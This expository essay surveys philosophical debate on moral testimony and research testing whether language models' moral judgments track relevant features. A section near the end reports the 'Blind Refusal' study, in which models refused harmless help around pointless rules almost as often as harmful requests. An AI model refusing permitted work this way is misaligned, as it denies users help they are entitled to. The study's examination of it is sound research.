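Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Both do the right thing, but only the first shopkeeper's act has moral worth. The second would presumably cheat if cheating paid better.

Hills adds the case of a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, unlike the shopkeeper who cares about profit. But Hills denies that his act has moral worth, because he acted on testimony and not for the reasons that make the act right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer.

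*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) summarizes the view of the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, doing it because one believes it is right is not enough.

Coetsee's *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes how Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is stealing, and therefore wrong. If Huck helps him because Jim is a human being who wants to be free, he is acting for the reason that makes it right, although he thinks he is doing wrong.

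Howell objects that people who defer can also act for the right reasons. In Howell's example, Bobby and Sally both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally has the right reason. On Arpaly and Markovits's account, she doesn't have it yet, because she would have to respond to whatever *makes* lying wrong, which the priest didn't tell her.

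The priest could tell Sally the reasons. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. They report that Hills accepts that testimony can pass on this knowledge, but not that people can then act for those reasons, because a person can know a reason without understanding it. So whether Sally's act can have moral worth depends on whether being told the reasons can give her understanding.

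Markovits thinks testimony can be enough even without the reasons. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have good reason to take it, even if you don't know how it works. Similarly, a reliable person's moral advice could itself make it right for you to do what she advises. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and doubts that Markovits can explain the corresponding difference between a virtuous adviser and someone who just follows her advice.

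### Can advice pass on understanding?

Hills's main example of the third premise involves two women, Mary and Eleanor. Mary has thought hard about eating meat and tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, so she now knows the reason as well as the verdict. But she can't say whether it would be wrong to eat fish, or animals that had lived in better conditions. She is like Alice, who had read why ammonia is polar but could not say anything about water.

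Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, answers as she does in the house-fire case that Eleanor simply knows less than Mary. Mary knows that farmers may keep animals in crowded stalls and separate them from their young, and that the animals may be terrified on the way to slaughter. Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some way. After several weeks of conversations with Mary, Eleanor might know enough to understand.

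In another of Sliwa's cases, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend, and his friend is sure to ask what he thinks. Samir sees that honesty might protect his friend but might also hurt him and damage their friendship, and he can't decide which matters more. Someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being matters more. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should be honest, even though someone else weighed the reasons for him.

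Samir's case shows that testimony can complete someone's understanding, as the word "traffic" did for the person with the late friend. Samir already knew every consideration, but it is less clear that he understands how to weigh them. If another friend met someone unsuitable, he might have to ask again. That would mean he still lacked the ability to draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, which is the ability Hills cares about most.

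### Why taking advice often seems fine

Sliwa also thinks Hills's conclusion is false, because people rely on moral testimony all the time without anyone minding. In one example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents for more money than the bride's, since his are richer. They may know exactly how both families would react and still not know whether it would be fair. They also know they would save money if the answer were yes, so they don't quite trust their own judgment, and they ask a friend.

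Hills would call this advice, which a person uses to guide her own reflection, rather than testimony, which she simply accepts. Sliwa replies that more reflection might do the couple harm, because they could easily talk themselves out of their friend's answer if following it turned out to be expensive.

So why do other cases seem odd? Sliwa suggests several explanations, none of which is special to morality:

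- A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. It is shocking that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask.
- Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so one friend's opinion is weak evidence. One art expert's opinion would be equally weak if experts disagreed about whether your painting was a real Monet.
- Some people ask for moral advice so that they can blame the adviser if things go wrong.

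Howell's app is a good test of these explanations. In his example, a man called Gary wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgment, so he consults the app on every moral question. Gary's source is reliable and he isn't trying to avoid blame, so neither expert disagreement nor blame avoidance explains our unease here. Sliwa could still say that Gary's ignorance bothers us, since he looks up even the easy questions. He would probably bother us much less if he looked up only the hard ones, which suggests that Sliwa has explained a good deal of the unease. People who would still object need a further explanation, such as Hills's.

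### When other people bear the risk

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that we sometimes have a duty to defer to a moral expert. Other things being equal, we ought to minimize our risk of doing wrong, and the expert may be less likely to make a mistake than we are.

Suppose you would decide 80% of a certain kind of case correctly and your adviser 95%, and that each mistake wrongs one person. In 100 cases, you would wrong about 20 people by using your own judgment and about 5 by following the advice, so you would wrong about 15 more people for the sake of your moral development. Sliwa similarly says that a person who ignores reliable advice because she wants her act to have moral worth deserves more blame, not less.

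A defender of Hills can reply that other things are not equal, because we lose some understanding when we defer. But we can often do as an adviser says today and work out the reasons later. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that even if testimony can't give us understanding, we wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it.

By 2013, Hills had accepted much of this. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not necessarily try to have just one. Likewise, Hills says, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. On this view, a virtuous person would rarely trust moral testimony, but trusting it is sometimes acceptable. This is much easier to defend than the original conclusion, and it still explains why we might hope for more from a friend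 than the ability to look things up.

### Is feeling missing as well?

Hills's six abilities all concern explaining and drawing conclusions. The philosopher Laura Callahan thinks moral understanding also involves a person's feelings and motives. According to *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding* (Slome, 2021), a critical reply to Callahan, she argues that this broader idea of understanding explains what is wrong with moral deference better than the traditional one does.

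Howell's character Urkel makes the view attractive. Urkel has mastered moral theory, but nothing ever strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and once it says yes, he can explain and justify any number of further verdicts. Howell grants that Urkel understands these verdicts but finds him seriously deficient as a moral agent. By contrast, Howell's Ursula is poor at giving or following explanations but reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings. Howell concludes that the trouble with deference lies more in character than in understanding, because a belief taken from the app may be unconnected to the person's feelings and motives. Callahan could reply that these feelings and motives are a part of understanding that Ursula has and Urkel lacks.

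If feeling matters, testimony has a further limitation. Wodak notes in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony* that both sides in the debate typically agree we should not approve of something just because a reliable person tells us it is good. An adviser could then give Eleanor every reason against factory farming and still leave out part of what Callahan has in mind.

Firsthand experience can supply something that testimony leaves out, but it isn't always clear whether what it supplies is a feeling. Sliwa quotes George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. Callahan could point to what Orwell felt, but Sliwa thinks Orwell gained a richer knowledge of what makes an execution wrong, because he saw in detail what it would destroy.

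Understanding can't require a feeling at every moment. A doctor who is numb after a night of emergencies still understands why she shouldn't abandon her last patient. Callahan's view is more convincing if it concerns how a person tends to feel and act over time.

### What exactly does a person understand?

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) asks whether moral understanding is always an understanding of why some moral claim is true. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager knows this would be wrong and can explain that he could never justify it to the people who need the medicine. But he thinks "So what?", decides that he should do whatever makes the most money, and goes ahead.

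Callahan takes cases like this to show that moral understanding includes motivation. Dishaw disagrees, and compares the manager with a man who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to greed. That man fails only in motivation. The manager never reaches that conclusion, so something is also wrong with his thinking. He understands why the act is wrong but not how its wrongness *bears on what he should do*. Dishaw argues that this relation, between a consideration and an action it counts for or against, is one of the main things a person with moral understanding grasps.

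Dishaw argues that we can often explain a fact without fully grasping every concept in it. For example, Alice may understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. Dishaw uses this point to answer the possible objection that the manager can't really know what "wrong" means.

Dishaw's other main case is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on what we think about people who don't care about right and wrong. Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a war zone. If she tells her parents, they will lose sleep worrying, but she can't keep it from them without lying. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie. Suppose this is wrong. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. Yet she has noticed both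 *morally relevant features* of her situation (the facts that count for or against a verdict) and has seen which way each one counts.

Dishaw compares Anna with a colleague, Xavier, who gives no weight to his parents' worry. If Xavier tells his parents everything because it never occurs to him that they might worry, he makes the right decision but understands less than Anna did when she made the wrong one.

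A defender of Hills could say that Anna at least partly understands why lying is wrong. Dishaw replies that a person might weigh the considerations sensibly without forming any belief of that kind. He imagines a young man in occupied France who feels at one moment that he must join the resistance and at the next that he must stay with his grieving mother. Dishaw admits that this version of the example is somewhat artificial, and he doesn't deny that understanding why an act is wrong is also moral understanding. But we often treat a fact as a reason without being able to explain why it is one. Someone who remembers on Sunday morning that she promised to help a friend move will get out of bed, even if she has no theory of why promises matter.

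### Who needs to understand, the adviser or the person advised?

These arguments are mostly about the person who receives moral advice. Whether the adviser has to understand is a separate question.

Suppose a patient asks a nurse not to tell his daughter what is wrong with him, and the daughter later phones to ask. The nurse consults a colleague, who remembers that the hospital's ethics committee once considered a case just like this and decided against telling the family. He doesn't know why, but his advice is still good, so in this case the adviser doesn't need to understand the reason. But when the daughter later comes to the hospital and asks the nurse for an explanation, "My colleague said so" isn't an adequate one. The nurse needs to understand for herself that the patient gets to decide who knows about his illness.

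A week later, the patient is unconscious and the doctors urgently need to know his drug allergies. Only his daughter knows them, and she won't answer until she hears what is going on. The committee has never considered this situation. A colleague who only remembers the old decision will say that the nurse should tell the daughter nothing. One who understands that the decision was meant to protect the patient's privacy, and that his life now depends on the daughter's answer, will advise telling her just enough to get it. This time the adviser needs to understand the reason for the decision, but the nurse, who has perhaps a minute to act, can just follow the advice.

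An adviser who understands may still be unable to explain. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably sees what to do, but when asked for a reason can say little more than "it's just the right thing to do". A friend asks her how to deal with a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie asks who else will be there and how these arguments usually go, which draws his attention to things he had overlooked. He leaves knowing what to do and why. On Hills's account, Julie lacks some of the abilities that understanding requires, but she has helped someone else to understand. This fits the argument in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when the two sides cooperate, rather than one simply deferring to the other.

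The person who takes advice also needs some moral judgment. Sliwa imagines Sara, who is bad at moral questions but generally acts rightly by following reliable advisers. Sara has little moral understanding, but she must have some, because she has to recognize kindness, sincerity and good sense to choose good advisers. Otherwise she is just lucky to have found them. Doctors and lawyers have qualifications that a client can check, but moral advisers don't. An app with a proven record would spare its users this difficulty, but someone would first have to judge whether its answers were right.

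## Do models judge moral cases by the features that matter?

Many people rate language models' moral advice highly, but good advice on a familiar kind of problem doesn't show whether a model responded to the facts that matter or repeated what people usually say. Models have read about far more moral cases than any person could remember. Similarly, a nurse who asks what to do about a patient's secret may get the same advice from a colleague who remembers an old committee decision as from one who understands the reason for it.

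### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a paper in *Nature* on how to distinguish moral performance from moral competence in language models. A model shows *moral performance* when it gives morally appropriate answers, however it arrives at them, and has *moral competence* only when it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026).

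Moral competence is a lower standard than the one Kant applied to his shopkeepers, because it only requires the model's answers to depend on the right facts, not good motives. Haas and colleagues think that proof of competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when people use it widely, for example to help decide who gets an organ transplant.

Moral competence is hard to test because a model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. In a dilemma that psychologists have used for decades, Heinz's wife is dying, and the only druggist who sells the cure charges ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can raise only half the price and must decide whether to steal the drug. Models' training data includes this dilemma and many discussions of it, so a thoughtful answer is weak evidence that a model can reason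 about theft.

### A case that only looks like incest

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new cases that mislead anyone who judges by resemblance to familiar ones. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father turns out to be a half-brother too. Such a case might involve a widower who has remarried but can no longer have children. At the couple's request, his adult son donates sperm, and a clinic inseminates the new wife, who gives birth to a boy. The son is the boy's genetic father, but within the family he is the boy's half-brother.

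In a case described in *Nature*, a man has a child with his father's wife without having sex with her. This resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest don't apply. Nobody deceived the father, and the son and his stepmother are not related by blood, so the child has no higher risk of inherited disease. Other facts matter, such as whether the son felt free to refuse and what the family will tell the child. A model that condemns the family for incest has judged the case by its resemblance to incest. A model that asks whether the son felt under pressure has done better, although a single good answer could be luck. The case also won't stay unfamiliar for long now that it has appeared in *Nature*.

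The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried something similar on people. In interviews around 2000, Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students said this was wrong, and many gave the risk of an unhealthy baby as their reason. When the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, they looked for another reason, and when they ran out of reasons they often stuck to their verdict anyway. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. It suggests that the reasons the students gave were not the basis of their verdict, since the verdict survived without them. (A student could also reasonably doubt that the siblings would come to no harm.)

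*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* applies Haidt's method to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, using stories about harmless acts that break a taboo. Unlike Haidt's students, language models hardly ever run out of things to say, so an interviewer could refute one reason after another and keep getting new ones, even if none of them affected the verdict. A more informative test is to change the story so that the reason no longer applies, for instance by adding the contraception, and see whether the verdict changes.

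### Changing one detail at a time

Haas and colleagues also propose giving a model many versions of one case, some with morally relevant changes and some with irrelevant ones. Suppose Omar tells his wife that he is working late when he is really at a casino. If he were instead at a friend's flat preparing her surprise party, the lie would probably be fine. Whether he lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A model that judges by the relevant features should change its verdict when the party replaces the casino, but not when only the day changes.

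Researchers need both kinds of change. A model that calls every lie wrong will pass the test with the days, and a model that changes its verdict at random will sometimes pass the test with the party. A surprise party is a standard exception to the rule against lying, so a model may have learned it along with the rule. Adding that Omar's wife dreads surprise parties and once made him promise never to give her one would help to detect this, because the standard exception would no longer excuse him.

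No one can write a fixed list of irrelevant details, because whether a detail matters depends on the case. The day of the week, for example, matters if Omar has promised to spend every Tuesday evening with his daughter.

The format of a question should make no difference either. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave very different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words.

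### Finding what matters in a messy story

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick out morally relevant features for themselves. They pointed out that most published test cases already identify these features. In one, a tech reviewer finds that a new product is poor and possibly harmful. The question is then whether she should criticize it publicly, which could damage the company's reputation, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. Readers don't have to find the considerations on either side because the case states them.

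In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 published cases, including Heinz's. They listed the relevant features, said how much each one mattered and why, reached a verdict, and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the analyses two at a time. From their choices, the researchers calculated a score β for each model, with the human answers fixed at 0. A model with score β should beat the human answer with probability

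1 / (1 + e^−β).

GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features. Its score of 0.33 means raters should prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people at this, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, which means raters should prefer its list about 41% of the time. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons for the features it had listed or in reaching a conclusion.

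The experiment shows that success on published cases can be misleading, but it doesn't show that irrelevant details were to blame. The new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, and nobody tested the models on the same stories without the extra details. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, which could mean that ordinary people are good at analyzing such stories or that the raters couldn't recognize a better analysis.

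Irrelevant material can also affect a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw and colleagues paired moral dilemmas with unrelated emotional pictures or short stories. The stories came from a database used in emotion research, and the team excluded any that were extreme or taught a moral lesson. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that such material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous.

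Kilov, Guyot and colleagues followed their 12-story experiments with a much larger one, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), and got a more favorable result. They selected 1,000 cases from more than 4,500 written by GPT-5.4. The cases covered themes such as harm, fairness and betrayal in four kinds of setting, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. The models then repeated the task with one of Shaw's stories or an unrelated chat placed before the case, or with irrelevant details added to the case itself.

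No person or language model graded the lists. Instead, a program converted each feature into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them,

**u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. For each feature in one answer, the researchers found the closest match in the other answer, and then they averaged these scores. A model's answers to the original and altered versions of a case had an average similarity of between 0.80 and 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. The measure can detect failures, because a much smaller model's answers fell to around the level for unrelated cases in several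 conditions.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both experiments, says the models "see right through the noise" in Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an overview of this research. That may be too generous, because an average can hide an important failure. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case. In the altered version, it finds nine of them again, with a similarity of 0.9 each, and misses the tenth, whose closest match scores 0.6. The average is

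(9 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.87,

which is better than any model's average in the study, yet the missing feature might be the one that decides the case.

Kilov and colleagues also worry that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list for every case. The comparison with unrelated cases largely rules this out, because such a model would score just as high on those.

The stable lists are consistent with Shaw's result, because a model can find the same features in both versions of a case and still weigh them differently after reading a sad story.

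### Marking models against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tests how well models reason from the features they find by grading their arguments. For this, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, such as one in which a user asks whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't do and has a weight from 1 to 3, positive for merits and negative for faults. An answer with every merit and no faults scores 100, and one with every fault and no merits scores 0. If a case has two merits with weights 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −3, an answer with only the first merit and no fault gets 3 points for the merit and 3 for avoiding the fault. That is 6 of the 8 possible points, or a score of 75.

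The best models scored roughly 60 to 70. Chiu and colleagues also graded the models' reasoning before the final answer. In their table of 14 models, the reasoning met an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against one another. (The text of the paper gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%.) Scores in mathematics and programming did not predict how well a model did.

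Zhu and Lazar object that a score of 60 or 70 means little unless we know how people would do on the same task. *MoReBench* offers a rough comparison. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, each analysis about 500 words long. These averaged 0.53, and analyses by other experts who argued for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. If those figures mean 53 and 55 out of 100, the experts scored lower than the best models. But this doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because longer answers can meet more criteria.

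Zhu and Lazar had the models write criteria for a good analysis, as the philosophers had done. An automatic judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's list, taking the points' weights into account.

| Model | Score for its own analysis of the cases | Philosophers' criteria covered by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
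| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know about most of the relevant considerations and that the original test didn't show this. But the list from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covers 81% of the criteria (last row), so covering them probably doesn't take much moral understanding. Considerations such as honesty and the effect on other people come up in most dilemmas, and a long enough list will include them. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, just as the models in the Potemkin study could define a concept more reliably than they could use it.

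More than twice as many points appeared only in the models' lists as appeared only in the philosophers'. But most of the models' extra points are about how to reason or how to present the dilemma, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion and admitting uncertainty. Among points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, 1,448 appeared only in the models' lists and 1,330 only in the philosophers'. That is still a good result for the models, since Zhu and Lazar chose the cases in which the philosophers seemed to have the most to add.

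Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers had made many criteria too specific, although they had been asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of the criteria in more general terms, another model reviewed the changes, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably arbitrary, but more general criteria are also easier to meet, and specific knowledge is part of moral understanding. Eleanor, who had learned from Mary only that farming is cruel, would meet a criterion that required her to mention cruelty to animals, but she might fail one that required her to say what farmers do to them.

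Results on a test of moral arguments also depended heavily on how researchers asked the question. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethics and asked models to work out the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. In one argument, it can be rational to refuse a machine that would give you nothing but pleasure and cut you off from reality, because friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of value.

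Twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 on a measure called F1. It combines precision P, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that gives five possible conclusions, one of them right, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.33. Kierans and colleagues saw models lose points this way. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, its score on those questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662.

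They also found that removing the passage an argument came from barely lowered the models' scores, and sometimes raised them. The models probably already knew these famous arguments. This is the facsimile problem again, because a model that can complete a famous argument from memory may be unable to apply it to a new case.

### Do a model's judgments fit together?

Someone who judges cases by their relevant features should judge them consistently. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One covers abstract values such as fairness and loyalty, and the other covers how wrong particular acts are. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary by Lazar's research group, MINT, reports that the models' answers were fairly consistent within each questionnaire. But their abstract values accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation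 in their judgments of particular acts, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

So people's judgments of particular acts were also only loosely connected to their stated values, and both models are now very old. Still, the result shows why a model's description of its own values is poor evidence of how it will judge a case.

MINT also describes a study by Samway and colleagues, who tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill some people unless someone diverts it towards others. The models appealed more often to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more often to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. At least some of the later explanations must have left out or replaced considerations from the reasoning.

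Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a simpler kind of consistency. For example, seven statements might describe outcomes for a rare frog, ordered from worst to best. In the first, it survives only in a laboratory tank, and in the seventh, it thrives everywhere it used to live. A model has to choose between one of these outcomes and something unrelated, such as a new library for a small town. If it prefers the fourth outcome to the library, it should be at least as likely to prefer the fifth, which is better for the frog, to the same library.

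The study used 100 ladders on subjects that included religion, personal freedom and the protection of species. Each model compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. If p₁ is the share of choices that the lowest rung wins against a given statement and p₇ the share that the highest rung wins, a coherent set of choices should satisfy

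p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ ... ≤ p₇.

The models also compared the rungs of each ladder directly with one another.

| Model | Chose the better of two rungs | Sets of choices in which no higher rung did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |

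The models nearly always identified the better rung, but they often did not apply this in their other choices. Ajayi and colleagues found that the medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, whereas earlier research by Mazeika and colleagues had suggested that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

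The percentages depend on a very strict rule. If a rung wins 10 of its 20 comparisons and the rung below won 11, the whole set fails, even if the win rates otherwise rise steadily, as they mostly did. But a model that always chooses the library passes. That may be coherent if the model gives libraries much more weight, but it means the win rates have no chance to fall from one rung to the next. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were unusually flat, with a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from choices that the ladder never affected.

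The reasoning models passed 89% of the sets of choices about protecting species, their best result, and 39% of those about personal freedom, their worst. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text. That is plausible for choices between freedom and something else, since people who value freedom differently will make different trade-offs. But hardly anyone would want *more* of what they value to count for less, so a model that mixes many people's views could end up less consistent than any of them.

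*Blind Refusal*, a 2026 paper by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, tests whether models can tell when a rule doesn't deserve to be followed. They collected realistic cases from online forums and used them to generate many more, in which someone wants help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or made by someone without the authority to make it, and helping would harm nobody. For instance, a resident might ask how to get her violin upstairs when her apartment building forbids musical instruments in the lobby, even in their cases. In the control cases, a model would be right to refuse, as it would if the resident wanted to get around a rule requiring a smoke alarm in every apartment.

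According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok was just as poor at telling the cases apart, but it tended to help, even with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases noticeably better, although every model sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it.

This is one of the clearest failures to respond to a relevant feature, because the point of a rule is what makes it worth following. But a refusal doesn't show that the model failed to notice that the rule was pointless. Lazar blames the models' training, which rewards them for obeying rules and may also make them enforce other people's. If so, the model would be like the waiter who could see the boy's hives but said what his manager had told him to say. Researchers could test this by asking the model separately whether the rule has a point and comparing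 its answer with what it did.

### What would count as a correct answer?

Moral judgments are harder to grade than mathematics answers because people disagree about many moral questions, and models do too. MINT describes a study of more than 10,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 87%. They can't both be good judges of those posts, but it is hard to say what the right percentage would be.

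Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, which Haas and colleagues call the problem of pluralism. They therefore suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticize existing tests for concentrating on whether models match human judgments. In his overview, Lazar proposes to ask whether an answer is *reasonable*, meaning well argued and within the range that a society of people with different values could accept. He admits that this includes some unpleasant views, such as a strict libertarianism on which we owe each other little beyond non-interference. He wonders whether we should demand more of very powerful systems than we do of our neighbours.

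Chiu and colleagues graded the reasoning partly to avoid this problem. This worked to some extent, since the experts' analyses scored about equally well whichever conclusion they defended. Tests that change one detail at a time also avoid much of the problem, because two people who disagree about whether Omar's lie is wrong can still agree that the day of the week is irrelevant.

However, people may not agree about every detail. Some religious traditions object to all donor insemination, so someone who condemns the widower's family on those grounds has not mistaken the case for incest. Eating a dead pet may harm nobody, but many people think we owe the dead some respect. A researcher who counts only harm as relevant will record that objection as a mistake.

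The results are even harder to interpret because the 1,000-case study, the ladder experiment and the test of moral arguments had no human participants. We can't tell whether a model that keeps its preferences in order 80% of the time does better or worse than a typical person. Haidt's students and the people in Nunes's comparison suggest that the human standard is not very high.

Most of these tests also ask a model to list considerations or argue from them, which doesn't show that the considerations produced its verdict. A model could list the son's freedom to refuse as a relevant feature of the insemination case and give the same verdict whether or not he was free. So the stable lists in the 1,000-case study are evidence that models can find relevant features in short texts, even among distractions, but much weaker evidence of competence in Haas's sense, which requires verdicts to depend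 on those features. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar is increasingly confident that they can already analyse individual cases well, but he distinguishes this from acting well.

The cases are also unlike most situations in which people need moral judgment. As Lazar points out, anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already decided most of what matters. Researchers have begun to use first-person video, which contains far more irrelevant detail. In one such test, EgoNormia, models did much worse than people at judging what someone in the video should do. Lazar's group found many of EgoNormia's multiple-choice questions ambiguous and has labelled 190 clips for a different test, which has no human baseline yet.

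Even video tests present the model with an explicit moral question. An AI agent sorting a hospital's email would have to notice, without being asked, that one of several hundred routine messages would reveal to a patient's daughter something the patient had asked the nurse to keep secret.

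## How far should people rely on models for moral judgment?

How much a language model needs to understand depends on how people use it. Suppose a patient wants to hide his illness from his daughter. His nurse could ask a model whether to tell the daughter and follow its answer, or she could ask for the reasons for and against and then decide for herself. The hospital could also let a model answer relatives' emails and decide what to reveal, with nobody checking the replies before they are sent.

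### Verdicts, reasons and actions

A user who wants only a verdict needs it to be right, and a system can give right verdicts without understanding them. Howell's imaginary app could be just a huge list of correct answers, and a nurse who followed it would still treat her patients well. But Howell assumes that the app is reliable. People trust a weather app because they can check its forecasts against the weather, and they have no similar check on moral verdicts. A model's record consists mostly of agreeing with people about cases they already find fairly clear. That record is a much better reason to trust the model in unfamiliar cases if it has moral competence, not just good moral performance.

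DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main philosophical accounts of testimony justifies believing something merely because it appears in a model's output. One of those accounts requires positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, which is hard to get for moral verdicts.

The model's understanding matters less when it gives reasons. "He told you this in confidence" is a good reason for the nurse to stay silent, whether or not its source understands it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, likewise argue that good reasons from an untrustworthy source are still good reasons, because readers can judge them for themselves. However, readers can judge only the reasons they are given. If the model doesn't mention that the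 daughter is the only person who knows the patient's allergies, a nurse who hasn't thought of this won't notice the omission.

Understanding matters most when the model acts, because no user checks its judgment before it has consequences. The model has to notice, for example, that a routine email raises a moral question, judge that question well, and then act on its judgment. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly.

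### What high ratings measure

In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, Appiah's New York Times column. According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

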